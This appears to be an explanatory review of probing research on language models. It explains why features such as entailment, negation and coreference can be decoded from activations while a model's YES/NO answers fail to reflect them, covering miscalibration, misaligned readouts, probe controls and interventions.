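# When probes and answers disagree: decodable semantic features and language model behavior

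## Probes, answers and three semantic features

Researchers use probing to study what information a neural network holds internally. They train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a feature of the input from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In language models, the probe's prediction can disagree with the model's answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were invalid. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one about 96% of the time.

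Conversely, a model sometimes answers correctly even though the probe finds nothing. Anyone who hopes to learn a model's beliefs or intentions from its activations, because its answers may mislead, needs to know how to interpret both kinds of disagreement. Entailment, negation and coreference are useful for studying these disagreements because the rules of language and logic usually determine the right answer for each item, which is rarely true for beliefs or intentions.

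### From text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token becomes a vector, which passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the computation as a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's initial vector and is updated by each layer. The activations in most probing studies are the values of this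 stream at one layer and one token.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A further function, softmax, turns them into probabilities, from which the software picks the next token, often simply the likeliest. For a yes-or-no question with a forced choice only two logits matter, and their difference, the margin, settles the answer:

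margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO); the answer is YES if the margin is above zero.

Free text is harder to score, since a model can write a whole sentence that contains neither word. The way researchers ask can even reverse their conclusion about a model. Millière describes a dispute about grammar in which Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were correct, and found low accuracy and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues (2024) arranged the same sentences in pairs that differed on one point, compared the probabilities that language models gave to each version, and found near-perfect scores on most of the constructions. "Behavior" can mean either kind of output, so researchers have to specify which one they measured.

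Much of the older evidence comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in masked words using the whole sentence instead of writing text from left to right. To get answers from it, researchers usually fine-tune it (train it further) to output a label such as "entailment" directly.

### How a probe works

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping from a system's activations to features which researchers define independently of that system. In practice a researcher collects labeled inputs, runs the language model on each one without changing its weights, and stores the activation vector *h* from a chosen layer and token. A linear probe then learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* such that

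score = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes out high for items that have the feature and low for items that lack it. The test uses items that the probe never met in training, since a good score on the training items may be mere memory. What the researcher holds out matters too. Villuri and colleagues held out entire logical structures, so that their probe could not succeed by recognizing a familiar pattern of proof.

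Most studies use a linear probe because a more powerful one can learn to compute the feature itself. Neuroscientists, who used such decoders before machine learning researchers did, call this problem "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues explain that a strong enough decoder could identify an object from retinal activity, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognizes objects. A probe's score also needs a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. Common baselines are a guess at the most frequent label and a probe on a network with random weights, which can do surprisingly well. Calling a feature decodable therefore means only that a named kind of probe predicts it from activations, on held-out data, better than stated baselines.

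Probing papers often report AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms), while papers on behavior report accuracy. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct after a cutoff has turned scores into decisions. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model's margins are 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions, and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. All four exceed zero, so the model always answers YES and its accuracy is 50%, although its AUC is 1. A cutoff of 3.5 would raise its accuracy to 100%.

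Comparing a probe's AUC with a model's accuracy can therefore exaggerate the gap between them. When both were measured by accuracy, the probe of Villuri and colleagues reached 89.8% and the model reached 50%. The probe still had an advantage, because its cutoff was fitted during training on labeled examples.

### Entailment, negation and coreference

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference benchmarks test whether a model can identify the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. The logic task in the opening case requires the same judgment about a list of premises.

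Negation reverses entailment. "Dance" entails "move", since whoever dances moves, so "not move" entails "not dance". *HELP* (2019), a dataset for this kind of reasoning, treats it as word replacement. In "some boys are dancing", the more general "people" can replace "boys" and the sentence stays true. Within the scope of a negation, only a more specific word is guaranteed to keep the sentence true.

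Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a benchmark on this reversal. Each of its 2,678 items is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the label is "neutral" when the order is reversed. Without "not", the two labels swap. Every item can be solved by finding the relation between the two differing words, then reversing it if "not" is present. Because the word relation is an intermediate step, a probe can test for it separately from the final label.

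After training on a standard inference dataset, BERT scored 94.4% on the items without negation and 2.2% on the items with it. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was getting the word relation right but almost always answering as if the "not" were absent. Geiger and colleagues traced the failure to the training data, in which only 38 examples had a negation in both sentences. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples made almost no difference, perhaps because few of them depended on this kind of inference. After fine-tuning on the negated items themselves, BERT reached 90.0% on negated items with new word pairs.

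Coreference holds between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. In one of Millière's examples, "The manager that the architects like doubted himself", grammar requires the pronoun to refer to the manager, even though "the architects" is closer to it. In Winograd schemas, which are harder, the reader can work out who or what a pronoun refers to only by using common sense.

| Feature | Example item | Question for the probe | Question for the model |
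|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Premises about a software build, then a conclusion: the application builds and the test system marks the module as tested. In the invalid version "application" and "module" trade places. | Do the activations at the answer token belong to a valid or an invalid conclusion? | Does the conclusion follow from the premises, YES or NO? |
| Negation | "The three children are not holding plants" / "The three children are not holding flowers" | Is the exchanged word in the first sentence more general or more specific than the one in the second? | Is the pair "entailment" or "neutral"? |
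| Coreference | "The manager that the architects like doubted himself" | Do the activations at "manager" and "himself" belong to expressions for the same person? | After "doubted", is "himself" or "themselves" likelier? |

### Decodable, used, correct

Studies often conflate three claims about a feature, namely that it is decodable, that the model uses it, and that the model answers correctly. A feature is decodable when a probe can recover it from the model's activations, whereas correctness depends on the output. The model uses a feature when changing the feature's encoding inside the model changes the answer in the way expected from the feature, so only an experiment that intervenes on the model can establish use.

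Decodability and correctness alone give four combinations:

| | The model answers correctly | The model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe decodes the feature** | Probe and answers agree | Decodable feature, wrong answers |
| **The probe does not decode it** | Correct answers, no decodable feature | Neither shows the feature |

The two cells at issue are "decodable feature, wrong answers" and "correct answers, no decodable feature". Each cell describes a set of items, because a single item is not enough to show that a feature is decodable. Answers count as wrong if they fail to follow the feature over the whole set. A model that answers YES to everything therefore belongs in the wrong-answers column, even though it is correct on half of a balanced set.

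Use has no place in the table, and it can be in doubt even where probe and answers agree. Researchers have several ways to test for it, and one further tool that reads activations without a trained probe:

- Erasure changes the activations so that a given kind of probe, usually a linear one, can no longer read the feature from them. If the answers stay the same, the model did not depend on what the probe was reading.
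- Ablation disables a component, such as a single attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with an average over many inputs.
- An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations on one input with those from another input and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.
- The logit lens passes an intermediate activation through the model's own unembedding matrix, as if the later layers did not exist, and shows which tokens it already favors. It leaves the model's computation untouched.

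None of these is foolproof. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeroing can push activations outside their natural range and that later components sometimes compensate for the damage. An interchange intervention can be too coarse when it swaps a whole vector that carries several features. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies a narrower version, which swaps only a learned subspace of the vector, to a BERT model fine-tuned for the plants-and-flowers benchmark.

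In the original study of that benchmark, Geiger and colleagues probed their fine-tuned BERT at 36 places, twelve layers at each of three tokens, and could decode the word relation at 34 of them. They then ran about seven million interchange interventions at the most promising place, the third layer at the exchanged word of the hypothesis. On four groups of items, the largest with 98 members, the answers changed just as the reversal procedure predicts. Such groups would hardly ever arise by chance. The model answers correctly and the feature is decodable almost everywhere, but the study demonstrated its use at just one place, for a small part of the benchmark. Geiger and colleagues tested every pair of items only at that place, so the model may well use the feature elsewhere too.

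Millière requires still more before claiming that a model represents a feature. Drawing on philosophical theories of representation, he requires that the activations carry information about the feature, that the model use this information, and that the activations can misrepresent the feature on some inputs. His evidence for the last condition comes from Giulianelli and colleagues (2018). On sentences where a model chose the wrong verb form, they adjusted the activations to move a probe's reading towards the correct grammatical number, and the model's accuracy rose.

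### From "the model knows" to "does the model use it?"

In the 2000s neuroscientists trained classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. From 2015 computational linguists trained similar classifiers, called probes, on vectors for single words, and then on whole sentences and translation systems. Between 2018 and 2020 BERT became the model they probed most. Probes recovered parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, coreference and complete parse trees from its activations. Parts of speech seemed to appear in earlier layers and coreference in later ones, which is roughly the order in which earlier hand-built language-processing systems handled them.

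The probe results alone do not show that BERT could use all this information. Belinkov collects statements from early papers that infer what a network encodes from a probe's success or failure. Conneau and colleagues (2018) took success to mean that the network was "storing readable tense information". Adi and colleagues (2017) took failure to mean that the property was not encoded, or at least "not encoded in a useful way". These inferences fail in the two cells at issue, where a feature is readable but does not show in the answers, or the answers are good without a readable feature.

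The first widely cited warning about probes themselves came from John Hewitt and Percy Liang in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing, and proposed judging a probe by how far its score on the real task exceeds its score on this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that controls are needed but objected that this one bears little resemblance to language, because it gives a word like "love" the same tag whether it is used as a noun or a verb. According to Belinkov, later work found that the two papers' criteria are almost equivalent.

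Another warning was that a model may not use what a probe finds. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed it did. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, but probes could still decode it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased features from BERT and measured how much its performance fell. A probe's accuracy on a feature did not reliably predict the drop. However, Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the more easily a probe could extract a feature, the more the model's predictions agreed with that feature.

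*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents the random-label control as the check on a high probe score. The control can show that a probe has learned the task by itself, but not whether the model uses the feature, because it doesn't intervene on the model's computation.

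## Why decodable information and answers can come apart

When a language model must choose between YES and NO, its last layer produces a vector *h* at the answer position, called the final state. This vector determines the margin *m*, and the sign of *m* determines the answer *A*. Either step can lose information about a feature, and no later step can restore it.

### What the chain can lose

Information theorists call this principle the data-processing inequality. Write *Z* for the right answer, and H(*Z* | *h*) for the uncertainty about *Z*, in bits, that an ideal observer still has after seeing *h*. Then

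H(*Z* | *h*) ≤ H(*Z* | *m*) ≤ H(*Z* | *A*)

An ideal decoder of the final state therefore never does worse than the model's own answers. If a model's forced choices are all correct, *h* must contain the right answer. A linear probe could decode it, because the margin is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, and a probe with the same weights would give the same answers. So when a model answers correctly and a probe fails, either training missed those weights, or the probe was applied to an earlier layer or another token, or it was trained on an intermediate feature such as the word relation in the plants-and-flowers items.

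The inequality doesn't show where a model that answers badly has lost the feature. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) demonstrate this with an invented model in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The correct class *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state is simply *Z*. The logit for class zero is always 0, and the logit for class one is *Z* − 2, so it is either −2 or −1. Class zero always wins, so the model is wrong whenever *Z* is 1, while a probe on the final state is right every time. The output step preserves *Z*, because the logit for class one determines it exactly. The remaining uncertainty about *Z* is zero bits given either the state or the logits, and one bit given the answer, so all the information is lost when the model compares the two logits.

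A fairer test compares a decoder of the final state with a decoder of the logits on the same items. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout training. On 193 items that the fully trained model got wrong, they detected no advantage for the final state. At an early checkpoint, the decoder of the logits did better, which is impossible for ideal decoders under the inequality. Fitted decoders can violate it, and these were trained on only 20 examples per class and tested on new prompt wording.

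The inequality also does not establish whether the margin holds more or less information than a vector probed at a middle layer. After that layer, attention can still bring in information from other tokens, so the margin may hold more.

The same inequality raises a puzzle about probing. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a feature than the text does. For example, an ideal observer could tell from the premises and conclusion alone whether the conclusion follows, without a language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses the inequality to prove, without training a probe, that vectors for words in context hold at least as much information about a label as vectors for the words alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that BERT's vectors provably contain the same information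 about any task as the sentence, yet are much more useful in practice.

*Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that probes should estimate usable information, the part that a specified kind of decoder can extract, rather than mutual information. Processing can increase usable information. Using a linear probe then means adopting a hypothesis about how the model encodes the feature.

### Three failures between the final state and the answer

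The margin on an input *x* is

m(x) = *u* · *h*(x)

where *u* is the unembedding vector for YES minus the one for NO. The final state can have thousands of dimensions, but the forced choice depends only on its component along *u*. Anything at right angles to *u* makes no difference.

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average final states for valid and invalid conclusions. The average margins then differ by *u* · (μ₁ − μ₀). The answers are accurate only if this difference is large compared with the spread of margins within each group and zero falls between the two groups of margins. Villuri and colleagues use these conditions to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may reveal nothing about a feature.

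| Failure | AUC of the margin | AUC of a probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the margin ranks the items well, but nearly all margins lie on one side of zero | High | High | A different threshold |
| Misalignment: the state separates the items in a direction that *u* misses | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence: neither the margin nor a probe separates the items | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Nothing that relies on reading the state |

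The invented model above is miscalibrated, because a threshold of −1.5, between its two possible margins, would make all its answers correct. "Absence" is a strong word for the last row, since it covers only the probes, layers and tokens tested. A margin can also rank items backwards, with an AUC near 0. In that case, the feature affects the output with the wrong sign, and moving the threshold does not help.

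### A worked example

Suppose half of the conclusions are valid, and margins are normally distributed with a mean of +5 for valid conclusions, a mean of +3 for invalid ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With the threshold at zero, the model answers YES to practically every valid conclusion and to 99.9% of the invalid ones, so its accuracy is about 50%.

To get the AUC, take one random valid and one random invalid conclusion and subtract the margins. The result is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. It exceeds zero with probability

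AUC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Now move the threshold to 4, one standard deviation from each mean. Accuracy becomes Φ(1), or about 84%. No threshold does better, because the groups overlap. Subtracting 4 from every YES logit would have the same effect, and it would leave the ranking of the items exactly as it was.

The same formulas closely predict the results for the Qwen3-0.6B model that answered YES to everything. Its group means were 1.72 standard deviations apart, which implies an AUC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5%. Villuri and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.887, and an accuracy of 81.0% after fitting one threshold.

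In the next case, the feature is equally strong but lies on another axis. The final state has two coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and *u* points along the first. Both groups average 4 on the first coordinate. On the second, valid conclusions average +1 and invalid ones −1. As before, the model answers YES almost every time, but the margins of the two groups now have the same distribution. Any threshold on the margin that accepts a share *p* of the valid conclusions also accepts a share *p* of the invalid ones, so accuracy is always (*p* + 1 − *p*)/2, or 50%. A probe on the second coordinate has an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84%, the same as the margin could achieve in the miscalibrated case.

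Misalignment can be partial. In this example, if *u* has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the feature's axis, the group means are 2 cos θ apart on the margin. At 60 degrees, the separation is half what it would be if the two were aligned, and the AUC is 0.76.

In real activations, the spread differs between directions, so the angle alone is a poor guide to how well a direction separates the groups. Villuri and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.19 to 0.26 between *u* and the difference of the group means, yet in the 4-billion-parameter model the margin separated the groups as well as the best probe direction did. Directions are also hard to interpret because a model can write a feature along one direction while a probe reads it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular unless the lengths of the vectors are restricted.

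Misalignment can arise in training because a model has to learn its unembedding matrix as well as its activations. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia checkpoints on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which call for "are" rather than "is". After 512 training steps, less than half a percent of the total, a probe on the final state of the largest model they tested identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. But the model's choice of verb was at chance, as was a probe given only the words of the prompt. In a smaller model at step 1,000, the final state favored "is" when multiplied by the unembedding matrix from that step, but "are" when multiplied by the fully trained matrix.

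A constant preference for "is" would also put accuracy at chance, so distinguishing misalignment from miscalibration also requires the margin's AUC. The experiments do link the gap to the unembedding matrix. When He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned, the gap was larger in models whose matrix learned more slowly. However, they ran each setting only once, and in the larger models, answer accuracy caught up with probe accuracy on several tasks later in training.

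### How a probe can succeed on its own account

A high probe score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorize by also training it on random labels. The real task is to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each word is assigned one random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

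A linear probe and a small neural network probe were almost equally accurate on activations from ELMo, a forerunner of BERT, but the neural network probe could memorize far more.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

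On another task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger network did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. Dropout, which is commonly used to limit memorization, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model holds a feature. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it because it is a good predictor of the word's tag.

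This control works because words recur. Whole arguments rarely do, so a probe trained on randomly labeled arguments would be at chance on new ones, however much it had memorized. For a feature like validity, the greater danger is a surface cue, meaning wording that happens to correlate with the label. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and probed again. Nobody can judge validity without premises, yet the AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. The probe without premises reached 0.933 when the invalid conclusions were negations of the valid ones, but only 0.592 when they used the same words in exchanged roles. The probe with premises still reached 0.915 on the exchanged-role items. The state therefore does contain information about validity that depends on the premises, but items built by inserting a negation are a poor test of it because a probe can score well on them from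 the conclusion alone.

Correlated features can also make probe results misleading. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines arithmetic in three language models and finds 89% of 1,620 candidate cases decodable. But the probes for different concepts mostly read overlapping parts of the activations, partly because the concepts are functions of the same digits.

Even without any cue, a linear probe may find a feature that serves no purpose in the model. For example, a feature might be present when exactly one of two properties holds. If the activations encode only those two properties, each as +1 or −1, no linear probe can find the feature, because it depends on their product. Once some unit computes the product, a linear probe can easily read the feature. A wide network with random weights computes many nonlinear mixtures of its inputs, and a linear probe can approximate the product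 with a weighted sum of them.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can fit almost any sufficiently smooth target to within any chosen error if the network has enough random features. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for a probe to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly.

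The theorem does not give the number of features needed, so they also tested vision models of realistic size, using probes to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. On a trained model with 768-dimensional activations, the probes explained 88% of the variation in position. On an untrained copy they explained 33%, or 66% once the probe was better tuned. At this width training clearly added something, but the 66% shows how much of a good score is possible without it.

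Kutluozen and colleagues then tested the reverse direction and found that the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained model's. A probe can therefore recover a feature well from activations that mostly vary for other reasons.

### How a probe can miss a feature

A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, but some encodings cannot be separated that way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition in a spiral, and one type of recurrent network encodes a token's position by distance from a center, like the layers of an onion. On a circle of seven days, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but not Monday and Thursday.

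A probe's accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead tested whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A stone's color depends on the combination of its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe misses such a combination unless the model has already computed it.

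Superposition is another obstacle. A model can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few are active at once. Suppose four concepts lie in a plane, pointing east, west, north and south, with exactly one active at a time, and a probe must detect whether the active one is east or west. If each concept had its own dimension, a linear probe could simply add the east and west dimensions. In the plane, the four points alternate around the center, so no straight line separates east and west from north and south. A nonlinear decoder can still detect the feature by checking whether the horizontal coordinate is larger in absolute value than the vertical one.

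*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, nonlinear methods can recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, whereas linear methods need about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,096. These estimates omit the constants in the underlying bounds, and they concern recovering all the concepts, so a probe for one chosen feature may well succeed. The paper also shows that a linear probe can be perfectly accurate on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones.

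Finally, a probe may miss a feature because it was trained on the wrong layer or token. In the YES-only model of Villuri and colleagues, probes on the first few layers scored no higher than 0.60, while probes from layer 16 on scored 0.95 or more. Testing only layer 4 would have suggested that the model barely encodes validity. The choice of token also matters, because attention may not yet have carried the feature to the probed token.

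A probe can also become less accurate as the model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on a base model and applied it, unchanged, to later versions of that model that were further trained on coding problems. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. A new probe trained on the last version reached 79.2%, so about half of the drop came from the old probe no longer fitting the model.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient for use

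In the misaligned example the probe was 84% accurate, but moving an item along the second coordinate flips the probe's reading without changing the model's choice. High accuracy is therefore not sufficient for use. (The argument holds for the final state. At an earlier layer, a direction at right angles to *u* may still matter, because later layers can convert it into a difference along *u*.)

A model can also use a feature that a linear probe on the same layer cannot read accurately. In the superposition example, no linear probe gets all four cases right, but a feedforward block can compare the sizes of the two coordinates and pass on the result. A probe on a later layer might then read the feature correctly.

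A probe's weights alone do not reliably show which features affect a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements into components using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as sums of many features, few of which are active at once. Removing features chosen for both their closeness to the probe's direction and how active they were changed the model's answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for closeness alone.

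## Probe and answer compared on the same items

Researchers need to score a probe and a model's answers on the same items and the same scale to measure a gap between what the probe can decode and what the model answers. They also need the AUC of the model's own margin, because a probe can add little if that margin already ranks the items well. According to Villuri and colleagues, earlier work left out this baseline. Their study takes all three measurements on logic items that leave few other ways to score well.

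### One change to a valid conclusion

The items come from an existing collection of 30 proofs, each 8 to 16 steps long. Each proof has 20 versions with the same logical structure but different topics, which gives 600 sets of premises, each with a conclusion that follows. The prompt contains the numbered premises, one candidate conclusion, and an instruction to answer with only YES or NO.

For every valid conclusion, a language model wrote a foil, an invalid conclusion that differs by a single change in meaning. The 600 valid conclusions and their foils make up the 1,200 trials. In 527 foils, the change turns a statement into its negation or back again. Another 46 name a different entity from the premises, and 27 swap words between the two halves of the conclusion, as in the software example with "application" and "module". Because foils from a language model might share a style that a probe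 could pick up, Villuri and colleagues also wrote four rules that generated 503 more, for instance by strengthening "some" to "all".

They trained each probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each structure in turn. They chose the layer without looking at the test structure, and chose layer 18 all 30 times. The probe's AUC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on every structure. Two baselines that use only the text did much worse. Word overlap between premises and conclusion had an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder had 0.642.

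The overall score still overstates how well the probe does, because almost nine in ten foils in the 1,200 trials are changes of polarity, which a probe can often detect without the premises. On the larger set that includes the rule-made foils, the AUC was 0.994 for negations, 0.917 for role swaps and only 0.76 to 0.81 for swapped entities. With every type of foil weighted equally, it averaged 0.900. The probe scored 0.828 with premises taken from a different item, barely more than the 0.817 it scored with no premises. The rest of its score therefore depends on how the premises relate to the conclusion, and this dependence is strongest for role swaps.

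Qwen3-0.6B's answers reflected none of this. The model also answered YES to the 503 extra foils, and it kept answering YES when the prompt listed the two options in the opposite order. Negating the question reversed every correct answer, but the model still answered mostly YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%, below chance. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were for foils, for which YES was now correct.

### A verdict lost at the threshold

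The margin ranks the same items with an AUC of 0.887 and needs no training. Its average is 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so every answer is YES and the problem is mainly miscalibration. Villuri and colleagues reached the repaired accuracy of 81.0% by fitting a single threshold on 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth.

Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without any labeled examples. However, it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, and nobody would know that proportion for real arguments. Another common correction estimates a model's preference for YES from inputs without content and subtracts it. That method reached only 55.9%, because the estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder text.

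Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, almost exactly what the fitted threshold achieved. Villuri and colleagues compared each trial's margin with and without the examples. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). This suggests that the examples mostly moved the threshold and did little to improve the model's judgment of logic. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79, so the examples also reordered some items.

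Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering brought it to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins gets close to that result, so a better threshold cannot explain it. Villuri and colleagues suspect that the reasoning adds computation, but they did not investigate how.

The preference for YES predates training on human feedback, so it does not come from people's tendency to reward agreeable answers. The base version of the same model, which had no such training, already answered YES almost every time, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4-billion-parameter base model had no such offset and was 91.4% accurate.

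### Larger models and other prompts

Larger models of the same family leave the probe much less to add.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
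| Probe minus margin (from unrounded scores) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model looks worse than the 4B model only in free text. In 113 of its 1,200 responses it wrote neither YES nor NO, which counted as an error, and on the remaining responses it was 93.7% accurate. Anyone who compared a probe with free text alone would have found a sizable gap in the 8B model and might have mistaken it for hidden knowledge. The gap arose because the model did not follow the instruction to answer in one word.

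To test how far the threshold explains answers in general, Villuri and colleagues varied the prompt for five models from three families. They combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations across the models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), and every model was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The ranking of the items varied far less, with a spread in margin AUC for a given model between a half and an eighth of the spread in accuracy. However, a threshold fitted to one phrasing does not transfer reliably to another. When the offsets of two phrasings differed by two standard deviations, using the threshold from one on the other gave an accuracy of only 63 to 75%.

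The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters, for example B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each group. A fitted threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 0.97. An auditor who looked only for high AUCs could wrongly conclude that the model couldn't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

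### What the margin leaves for the probe

On the logic items, the claim researchers often make about such results, that models know more than they show, is true of the models' answers but barely true of the scores behind them. Most of what the probe found could be read from two logits, without access to the activations. The probe's remaining advantage, 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest, is statistically detectable, though at 8B the confidence interval starts just above zero. On the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time, so access to the activations can still correct some errors.

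The probe was trained on more than a thousand labeled examples to find the direction that separates these particular items, while the unembedding direction had no such training. Even the probe's small lead could therefore come partly from cues in the wording of the conclusions that are irrelevant to validity.

A second task removes such cues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves ("move 3 units left"), and the candidate conclusion gives its final position. Each foil is the true end point of another path of the same length, so the candidate alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so both barely separated true conclusions from foils. The probe's low score is useful evidence for the method,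 because a probe with 1,600 trials and a separate weight for every entry of the activation vector could easily have produced a spurious verdict.

On paths of two or three steps, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. That difference of 0.118 is the largest in the study and lies above the range of 0.008 to 0.076 that Villuri and colleagues give when summarizing the probe's advantage. It also occurs on the items with the best control for surface cues. A small model that only partly solves a task may therefore encode more information that is missing from its output than the logic results suggest.

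Villuri and colleagues turned to yes-or-no questions after trying the more usual design, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. In that design, a classifier given only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probe did for the 4B model (an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading). The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. Automatic grading by keywords added to the problem because it rewarded surface features that the probe could also detect. A probe's success on free-form answers is therefore weak evidence that models hold factual knowledge they fail to state, though these results don't refute that wider claim.

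### Causal questions with a wider gap

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a much larger gap on causal questions. They used 80 short stories whose facts contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked nine models whether one thing causes another. The models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered with 35.0 to 52.5% accuracy, while a linear probe trained on stories that agree with common sense reached at least 96.9% on every model.

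Ding and Zhang paired each question with a minimal variant that swaps cause and effect, and required the probe's reading to reverse between the two. To check the probe's capacity, they trained other probes on random labels; these probes scored about 0.64 to 0.69. They also built a sham direction from nonsense stories, using the same procedure as for the real one, to test whether any direction built that way would work.

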